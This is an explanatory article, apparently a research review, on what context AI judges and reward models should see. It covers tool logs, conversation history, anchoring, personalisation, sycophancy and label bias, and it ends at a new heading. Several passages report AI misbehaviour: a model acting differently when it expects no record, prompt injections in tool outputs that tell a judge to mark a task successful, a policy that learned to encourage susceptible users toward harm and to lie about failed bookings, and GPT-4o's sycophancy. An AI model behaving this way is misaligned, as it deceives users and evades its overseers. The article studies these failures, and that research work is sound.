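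Recording tool calls may also affect what an agent does. OpenAI published the reasoning of a model in a hypothetical test that told it not to use code. The model considered breaking the rule, reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code it had executed, and decided to comply. This is a single example, but it suggests that a visible record can deter an agent from breaking a rule, and that a model may behave differently when it expects no record.

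Tool outputs carry a further risk because much of their text comes from strangers. A web page, email or shared document may contain instructions for any AI system that reads it, such as to mark the task as successful. The agent could also write such an instruction to a file and then open the file, so that its own words appear in the log as a tool output. A judge should treat everything in a tool output as material to assess and never as instructions, but telling it to do so doesn't guarantee that it will. The random codes in UK AISI's templates protect only against forged markers. A judge that browses the web faces the same risk on every page it opens.

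### Length and cost

On Mohammadi's support desk, the step judge took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 for the outcome judge. The step judge also read about 1,000 tokens per run instead of 580, and wrote three times as much. That is little extra computation for detecting four kinds of fault that the outcome judge cannot detect, but these runs had only about six steps with short outputs. Real agents may take hundreds of steps and open files that run to thousands of lines. Xu and colleagues found that judges tended to do worse as their sources grew longer, so a full log may reduce accuracy as well as require more computation.

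Judges with tools cost even more. Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools in their main comparison because of their budget, and they ran each office task on its own cloud computer. They also had the judge's model summarise long web pages before the judge used them. The summaries save space, but the judge can't see anything they leave out.

Spending more on the same judge may achieve little. Mohammadi ran the step judge three times per run and took a majority vote, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. Most of the invented promises that the vote missed were ones the judge had missed all three times.

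Some checks don't need a language model. A program with eight rules caught every planted fault of four types, at almost no cost and with no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. It missed the repeated order lookups and the invented promises. A ninth rule requiring the exact order of steps caught all the repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that had passed the other eight rules. In 25 of those 27 runs the agent transferred the case to a person more than once, and in 17 it did so without checking eligibility.

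A developer could therefore use programs to check amounts, permissions and the final state of the database, and give an AI judge the parts of the log relevant to the remaining questions. Since the step judge so often accepted invented promises, a separate judge could compare each claim in the final reply with the recorded tool outputs, though Mohammadi didn't test that arrangement.

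## Earlier turns and earlier scores in the judge's context

"History" in a judge's prompt can mean the user's conversation with the policy, the judge's verdicts on other items, or earlier scores and opinions about the item it is judging now. The conversation often determines whether a reply is right. The judge's verdicts on other items are irrelevant to the current one, and an earlier score for the same item is at best second-hand evidence. A profile built from the user's past chats is a separate matter because it describes the person rather than the conversation.

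### Replies that look right on their own

Suppose a woman planning a dinner for four tells a cooking assistant that one guest is allergic to peanuts, and asks for a main course. The assistant suggests cold rice noodles. She writes back that six people are coming, not four. In her next message she asks for a sauce, and the assistant gives her a good recipe for satay sauce, but it contains peanuts and serves four.

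| What the judge sees | What it can establish |
| --- | --- |
| Her last message and the reply | The recipe works |
| All her messages and the reply | The sauce could harm a guest, and there isn't enough of it |
| The whole conversation | Whether the sauce also suits the noodles the assistant suggested |

The same reply would have been fine if she had never mentioned the allergy or changed the number of guests. A judge that reads only the end of the conversation can't tell these two cases apart.

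A judge given the whole conversation won't necessarily use it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

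The judge can detect two of the seven types of flaw only by comparing turns. In one, the assistant contradicts something it said earlier, for example by calling something "the primary factor" and later calling it one factor among several. In the other, it fails to follow an earlier instruction, such as a request to skip the methods and discuss only the results.

The benchmark rates judges and pairs on one chess-style Elo scale. A judge has an even chance of a fully correct verdict on a pair with the same rating, and odds of 10 to 1 on a pair rated 400 points lower. Judges' ratings ran from 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hardest flaw was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, with a median rating of 1,525. At that rating, the formula gives Gemini a 92% chance and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. Invented answers and needless refusals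 both had a median of 849, which gives Gemini a chance of over 99% and gpt-oss-20b about 38%.

Doubtful labels may explain some of this difficulty. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found problems with 17, of which 11 involved a missing request for clarification. The rankings also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third.

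Weaker judges tended to blame evasion whatever the real flaw was. Opus 4.7 was a weaker judge than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and none of four rewritten prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, brought it up to Opus 4.6's level.

In training, a judge often scores one conversation at a time instead of comparing two. When judges scored a sample of 100 pairs this way, from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation over 4 points higher than the flawed one on average. The three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. A policy trained with one of these weaker judges would lose very little reward for forgetting an instruction in its fifth reply.

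### Does the judge need the assistant's earlier replies?

Earlier turns contain the user's requirements, but also replies that the policy wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models need to see their earlier replies when they write new ones, using 350 real conversations and four models. GPT-5, which saw the full conversation, judged a reply written with the full history against one written with less of it.

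Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary usually did no harm. Removing the earlier replies and keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly. But the researchers suspected that earlier replies might distract the judge as well as the model writing the new reply, so they repeated the comparisons with a judge that saw only the user's messages. That judge often rated replies written without the assistant's earlier replies about as good as those written with them.

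This difference may have arisen because the judge with the full history favoured new replies that resembled the old ones, or because the judge without it missed real faults, such as a reply that ignored the draft the user wanted to change. The experiment doesn't settle which. One of the researchers agreed with the full-history judge about quality in 74 of 80 comparisons, which suggests that any bias was small. However, a person who reads the same history could share that bias.

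There is better evidence that earlier replies mislead the models that write new ones. An AI annotator found material wrongly carried over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In a similar case, a user asked for code that plotted data one way and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the fault disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. Some of these faults would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but a long context alone doesn't seem to cause them.

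An AI judge could make the same kind of mistake. If the assistant invents a fact in its second reply, the judge may treat it as established when grading the fifth. This is an inference from how models write, and the effect may be weaker in a judge because it reads the replies in a transcript rather than as its own words.

Leaving out the assistant's replies doesn't work for every conversation. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that make sense on their own. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as a request to use a different programming language. The remaining 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback, and a judge often can't assess the answer to one of these without seeing the earlier reply that the user is referring to.

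In training, the policy could also learn to plant a false claim early in a conversation to make a later answer look right. A developer could therefore give the judge the user's messages as requirements and the assistant's earlier replies as claims to check. Summaries would shorten the prompt, but in this study the model under test wrote its own. A policy that did this during training could choose what the judge learned about its earlier replies.

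### Verdicts that pile up

Developers often have a judge grade many items in one long conversation because it is cheaper than starting a new one for each item. The judge's context then contains all its earlier verdicts when it grades the next item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects 12 models from five providers, using about 84,000 calls.

The models gave yes-or-no judgments on 63 items, deciding whether some code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item alone, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were scripted, and all were correct. They were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

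Adding this history changed a model's majority answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Each majority came from ten runs with random sampling, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes.

The average shift was largest in GPT-4.1 Nano (0.34 standard deviations), Llama 3.2 3B (0.32) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.27, based on less data). It was 0.22 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.17 in both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3 4B shifted by 0.19 in the opposite direction, and two other Qwen models showed no clear effect.

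Temkit describes the average shift, about five percentage points, as a move towards "no", but the paper's own numbers contradict this, at least for code. For histories that are mostly "no" or evenly mixed, the paper subtracts the share of "no" answers without history from the share with it. Both results were negative, so "no" became less common. In separate measurements on code items, the probability of "yes" in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B started at 13% and 14% and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that they make a judge stricter.

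Several other results don't depend on the direction:

- Items on which a model was already unsure moved by 13.5 points on average, compared with 4.1 points for items on which it always gave the same answer.
- A mostly-"no" history changed the rate of "yes" and "no" answers by an average of 17 points in one direction or the other, and a mostly-"yes" history by 11.
- Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty. The experiment didn't test fewer than five.
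- An evenly mixed history had nearly as large an effect as a mostly-"no" one.

A control experiment suggests that earlier judging matters more than the length of the conversation. When 50 general-knowledge questions replaced the 50 mixed verdicts, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The surest remedy is a new conversation for each item, which removes the earlier verdicts but costs more. For developers who can't afford that, Temkit recommends mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail. The evidence for mixing is weak. Three models judged 21 items in a row, and when the good items came first, the models answered "no" more and more often. But an unbiased judge would have done the same, because the bad items came last. Mixing the items removed this trend, but the average shift from the models' usual answers rose from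 0.07 to 0.46 standard deviations.

The problem could easily arise in GRPO training. If a judge grades a whole group of responses in one conversation, it may give a response a different score when grading it sixth than when grading it first. The policy's rewards would then depend partly on the order of grading.

### A record of an earlier score

Some systems send a rejected draft back to the policy for revision and then ask a judge to score the new version. The judge's prompt may include the previous score. That score, like the name of the model that wrote an answer, is information about the work rather than part of it.

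In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts stayed the same across three versions of the prompt. The first contained no record of earlier attempts, the second described the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers picked at random from below the pass mark. The table compares the third version with the first.

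| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The changes in pass rate for the last two models are within the margin of error. The effect was weakest on code review and much stronger on summaries, creative writing and factual questions.

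In a closer test, GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with no record, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and previous score. Raising the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, so the judge seems to have reacted more to the existence of a failing record than to the number. On a summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27. The prompt never gave the previous score without an attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect of including both to the score.

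The judges could not have known that the scores were random, and a low score from a competent reviewer would be real evidence. But it would be evidence about the previous draft, which the policy has since changed. A developer also learns less from a second opinion that partly copies the first.

The researchers found the same problem in data from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns, where people had supplied the correct labels. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these with no record and 23.0% when the prompt mentioned a revision, but only 11.3% when the prompt also included the old, wrong label. On 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

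They also tried two instructions that might protect the judge. One told it to disregard earlier scores and attempts, and the other told it to analyse the work step by step before scoring. The table shows how much the full record changed GPT-4.1's results under each instruction.

| Instruction | Score for one summary | Accuracy on the 219 messages | Share of the 222 errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
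| None | −0.43 | −7.8 points | −10.4 points |
| Disregard the record | −0.46 | 0.0 points | −7.2 points |
| Analyse step by step | −0.63 | −5.5 points | −14.4 points |

The warning worked on one of the three tests and did little on the other two. Both instructions helped GPT-4.1 correct more errors overall, but it still did better without the old label. With step-by-step analysis, it corrected 36.9% of the errors when it couldn't see the label and 22.5% when it could. As with the false expert notes that Brown and colleagues tested, leaving the label out is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

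### Opinions from other agents

When several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers, the discussion can change both the answer and how a judge rates that answer. A single score mixes the two effects. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated them by having judges rate the same answer with and without seeing the discussion.

In the experiment, an agent answered a question, read the simulated opinions of six named people, and answered again. All six opinions supported the correct answer, all six supported a particular wrong answer, or three supported each. The questions came from three public benchmarks. Four small open models served as both agents and judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

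The opinions clearly affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a classifier's average estimate of support for the wrong answer was 14.2% when the agent answered again without reading any opinions. It fell to 9.0% after six correct opinions and rose to 32.6% after six wrong ones. Wrong opinions also more than doubled the estimate on the other two benchmarks.

The same opinions moved the judges' ratings in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, seeing the discussion led Mistral 7B to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. A researcher measuring how much bad advice harms an agent would therefore overestimate the harm with Mistral as the judge and underestimate it with any of the four that did the reverse. The analysis didn't check whether each answer agreed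 with the opinions, so it can't show which judges favored answers that matched them.

Information that settles the question had a much more consistent effect. When the four open models rated answers known to be right or wrong, they scored the right ones 1.59 points higher on a five-point scale. When they also saw the correct answer, the gap grew to 3.30 points.

Guerra and colleagues don't rule out showing judges a discussion, since it may help them understand an answer. They suggest that a judge could rate the answer before seeing the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. They haven't yet tested telling judges to ignore the opinions in the discussion. They warn that if the ratings serve as rewards, a judge's reaction to the discussion may carry over to the system in training. A developer could avoid this by using only the rating made without the discussion as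 the reward. The second rating should come from a new conversation, because otherwise the judge would have its first score in its context.

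## Rewards that depend on who the user is

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

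The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes in this update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

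The update also changed how the model used memory, ChatGPT's record of what a user has said in earlier chats. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Memory is part of the policy's input, but OpenAI doesn't mention any evaluator that had access to it. The thumbs ratings still depend on the user, because the user is the evaluator.

OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it partly repeated the signal that training had just optimised. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says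 the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Training on users' reactions

OpenAI published no figures on how the thumbs signal affected training, but Meta has published some for a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The model's input was up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message and the reply, with no user profile. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly.

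The reward model was very good at predicting which versions of the chatbot would get more hearts from users. When Han and colleagues applied it to ten versions that they hadn't directly trained to earn hearts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts to each version.

They then added this reward model to the training reward, alongside reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). When the new reward model had a weight of 0.1, the chatbot received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline model, and at 0.3 it received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot became more bubbly. When training optimized too heavily for hearts, the chatbot learned to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

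A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), modelled five user reactions, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The team kept two and used them to select training examples. According to the paper, how to use such signals in reinforcement learning is an open question.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people reward agreement in three public datasets where they chose between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, the winning reply was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Much of the preference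 for agreement appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Preferences in Chatbot Arena then favoured the agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since thumbs ratings are more like Chatbot Arena votes than like paid annotation, but human feedback doesn't always favour flattery.

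### When a good answer depends on the person

After the rollback, OpenAI promised more personalisation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company argued that "a single default can't capture every preference".

If 60% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one, a judge with no information about who is asking can predict at most 60% of the users' choices. A model trained on its scores would give everyone the short answer.

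Some differences between users also change which answer is correct. The safe dose of a painkiller is lower for a small child than for an adult. Telling a user to consult a pharmacist about a drug interaction doesn't help if the user is a pharmacist. Users often state such facts in the conversation, so an evaluator that reads it may not need a profile. A profile matters when the user doesn't repeat something she said in an earlier conversation, or has a preference she has never stated.

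A personalised reward model replaces r(x, y), the score of reply y to prompt x, with r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user. The simplest choice for u is demographic data such as age and country. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, build it instead from a user's past choices between pairs of replies, of which there are often only 5 to 15. Their method has three steps:

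1. A language model looks at a past question and its two replies, guesses which one the user chose, and explains why. Wrong guesses are dropped along with their explanations. The model makes ten attempts with random subsets of the choices, and the method keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it has held back.
2. The model turns those explanations into a short description of the user, called a persona.
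3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the guessing, and the method keeps the past choices that work best as examples.

An AI judge then receives the persona and the examples with each new pair of replies, and predicts which reply this user would prefer. Ryan and colleagues tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 users of PRISM, an international dataset about values and controversial topics. They kept only comparisons where five AI judges tended to disagree, so low accuracy is expected. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

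| What the judge knew about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | not available | 53.9% |
| Notes from past chats, like ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The paper's main gains are 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with a judge given the notes, and 3.4 points on PRISM, compared with a judge given nothing about the user. Past choices account for all of the improvement in this table, and the persona alone didn't help. The PRISM result is more certain because its margin of error is about 1.2 points, compared with about 4 on Chatbot Arena. Demographics didn't help here either, though they did help the smallest judge, a 3-billion-parameter model.

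Ryan and colleagues got still better results by fine-tuning a reward model on thousands of choices from the same two datasets, without information about who made them. It scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, and adding personas raised these scores by less than one percentage point. This suggests that a developer with plenty of data on users' general preferences gains little from profiling each user.

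These tests measured only how well a judge predicts what a user will choose. If a user likes to hear that his business plan is brilliant, an accurate personalised judge will predict that he prefers the response that says so. Ryan and colleagues therefore warn that personalisation could worsen sycophancy, and recommend separate checks against fixed ethical guidelines.

### A policy that learned whom to mislead

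Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on user feedback could go wrong for just a few users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user tells an AI therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most users reward sound advice, but some, called "gameable", reward encouragement to give in.

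The policy saw a description of each user's character. After training, it encouraged the gameable users and advised the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gameable. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible, so the policy could identify them from other cues.

Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Sound advice gets a reward of 0.8 from everyone, while harmful encouragement gets 1 from gameable users and 0 from the rest. A policy that can't tell users apart learns to give sound advice, because encouraging everyone would average only 0.02. If it can recognise the gameable users, it gets more reward by encouraging them and advising the rest. This raises its average reward from 0.8 to 0.804, a change too small for any developer to notice.

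Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the policy booked travel. The policy had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and when trained with the veto it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. The original therapist model and the one trained with 2% gameable users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

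The researchers simulated the users and built in the reward for harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o doesn't describe any targeting of particular users either. But such targeting can arise whenever a policy can recognise susceptible people and is trained on their ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are less exposed, because a policy normally knows nothing about the individual who will rate it and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

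### Profiles that only the policy sees

Several 2026 experiments gave user profiles to models without training them further. The profiles went to the policy, so the experiments show how profiles change a model's answers but not how they would change a judge's scores.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with one particular fictional user. A grader with notes on each claim's validity counted cases of "inappropriate agreement", meaning failure to challenge a claim that called for it. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed when other text came before the message.

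| Text before the message | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and code | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and code, no profile | −1.45 |

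The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The effect seems to come from the match between the person and the claim, since someone else's profile made little difference. The researchers wrote the messages to fit the profiles, so real profiles, which are often patchy or out of date, may have less effect.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with user profiles, memories of past chats, or both, and report that sycophantic bias worsened by 61.7% on average. This is a relative change on a different scale, so it isn't comparable with the 6.97 points. It also partly measures how far an answer moves from a generic one towards the user's preferences, and personalisation is meant to cause some of that movement. Their other results are easier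 to interpret. Models brought up personal details when they were irrelevant to the question, and left out options that would have been useful to the user.

### Judges that reward agreement or a show of familiarity

A judge can favour agreement without knowing anything about the user if its instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

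They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on each rubric, and on a second rubric that favoured the opposite of the same value. After 1,000 steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and it was positive for all 20 values. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.9%, only about two points lower than with the first kind. The researchers had picked the 20 values because these seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

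A judge may also mistake a good answer or a familiar tone for personalisation. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had models answer 100 prompts without any information about the user, then asked a judge to rate the answers from 1 to 10. In one condition, the judge compared each answer with a randomly chosen list of user traits.

| Who wrote the answer | Quality | Personalisation, judge knows nothing about the user | Personalisation, judge has a list of traits |
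| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to write as if it knew the user well | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |

When the judge had no facts to check, it gave almost full marks to responses that pretended to know the user. The list of traits removed most of that effect, but it also widened the gap between the large and small models from 0.35 points to 1.46, although neither had personalised anything. A policy trained on these scores could score higher by sounding friendly and writing well, without learning anything about the user.

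Their remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions. It rates a reply on ten traits of style, such as how elaborate or how casual it is, and a program combines the ratings:

r = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p₁₀J₁₀(y),

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating of reply y on trait j, and pⱼ is how much the user likes the trait, with a negative value for dislike. In the benchmark, the user's own writing style determines these preferences through a random rule. An enthusiastic writer might want persuasive answers in one run and the reverse in the next.

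Each preference is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the reply. If a policy ignores the user, its expected reward is zero, even if the judge overrates elaborate answers. A policy can do better only by learning the rule from feedback and recognising the user's style. The best method that Spohn and colleagues tested uses a classifier to predict a style from the user's past messages, then instructs the model to write in it. With Qwen3.5-27B, this method served 179 users better than the impersonal answer did for every 100 it served worse.

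The guarantee depends on the random rule, so it applies to the benchmark but not to a product. If most real users like elaborate answers, a judge's bias towards elaboration won't cancel out. Dividing the work this way is still useful, because the judge never sees the profile and a developer can read exactly how the user's preferences affect the score.

### Dialects and languages

Removing the user's profile doesn't hide who the user is, because people's writing reveals a good deal about them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. After programs translated the prompts and replies into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, the reward models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for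 12 of them. One reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but a reply giving out a PIN when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

All 17 reward models also scored the original replies higher than the translated ones. This may be due more to the translation than to the dialect, since speakers had rated the naturalness of similar translations at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, 6 of the models preferred mainstream English, 9 preferred African American Language and 2 showed no clear preference.

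*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found unstable preferences. Reward models scored single words unique to the dialect higher than those unique to standard American English, but they penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is therefore weak, while the loss of accuracy is better supported.

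Comparing scores between languages is also difficult. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), eight judges and reward models scored the same content in different languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and the reward models scored English lowest.

The effect of such a bias on the policy depends on which replies training compares. If a reward model adds 0.3 to every reply in Hindi and all the replies in a GRPO group are in Hindi, subtracting the group's average removes the bonus. If half of them are in English, the bonus pushes the policy towards Hindi. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the reverse problem, in which a chatbot answered Hindi speakers in English and its reward model was found to favour English replies to Hindi prompts. After the developers added preference data to correct the reward model and retrained the chatbot on examples of the failure, the share of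 replies in the wrong language on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Subtracting the average can't remove the errors that Mire and colleagues found, because those errors change which of two replies to the same prompt scores higher.

### Stated needs, guesses and facts

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse, so keep it short. Which antibiotic is best for flu?" Her profile, which a program compiled from old chats, includes a guess that she distrusts official advice. A judge could use her request for a short answer to decide how long the answer should be, and her job to decide whether it can use medical terms. Neither changes the fact that antibiotics don't work against flu, which is caused by a virus. The guess about distrust would mainly help the judge predict that she will dislike being corrected.

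Her request is also more reliable than the guess. Ryan and colleagues compared their personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. An AI judge rated the best personas a strong match for their own user 56% of the time, and for a randomly chosen user 46–47% of the time. A wrong guess would shape a user's rewards without her noticing, whereas she can correct a request she made herself. She can at least read and change a persona written in plain text, which isn't possible with methods that store a user as a list of numbers.

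An evaluator should see facts about the user when the correct answer depends on them, as a dose depends on a child's age. If the policy doesn't know the age, the evaluator has to give credit for asking, as with the ambiguous question about phones. A judge also needs a record of what the user knows to check a reply that begins "Since you already know the basics". Without one, it may reward a reply for merely sounding familiar with the user, as the judge in Spohn and colleagues' test did.

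## Labels that say who wrote an answer and what the verdict will cause

A judge's prompt may also contain information about who wrote an answer or what will happen because of the verdict. Developers sometimes add this information on purpose, but it can also get in through a detail such as a filename. The usual way to test whether it affects the verdict is to change one label while keeping the answer fixed.

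### Swapping the labels on two texts

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. The prompt included a made-up statement about each text, for example that an expert had written it or that it dated from 1950. The judges then saw the same pairs with the two statements swapped.

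GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. It favored answers labeled as an expert's over those labeled as from an unknown source by 18 points. It favored answers labeled as human over those labeled as AI by only 4 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs, but for stories the difference was 16 points.

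*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, all now old models, and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how many percentage points the labels shifted the verdicts of four of the judges on the stories. A negative number means a preference for the other label.

| Preference tested | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
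| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 over 1950 | 16 | 9 | 71 | 14 |
| Human over AI | 16 | 7 | 25 | 11 |
| Educated over uneducated author | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 |
| Old over young author | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| Male over female author | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black over white author | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Gender and ethnicity had little effect in the paper's figures. These are net differences, although the paper describes them as the share of verdicts that changed. If swapping the labels moved ten choices towards the male label and ten towards the female one, the figure would be zero.

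The judges rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their choices. They never did in the 2025 study, and in the larger one an average of 10% of explanations mentioned the label on factual answers and 2% on stories. Qwen3-235B was an exception. On factual answers, it mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and ethnicity in 46%, although ethnicity barely changed its choices overall. A developer therefore can't rely on a judge's explanation to show whether a label influenced it. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the judge had probably already decided when it wrote the reason.

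### The same text under different filenames

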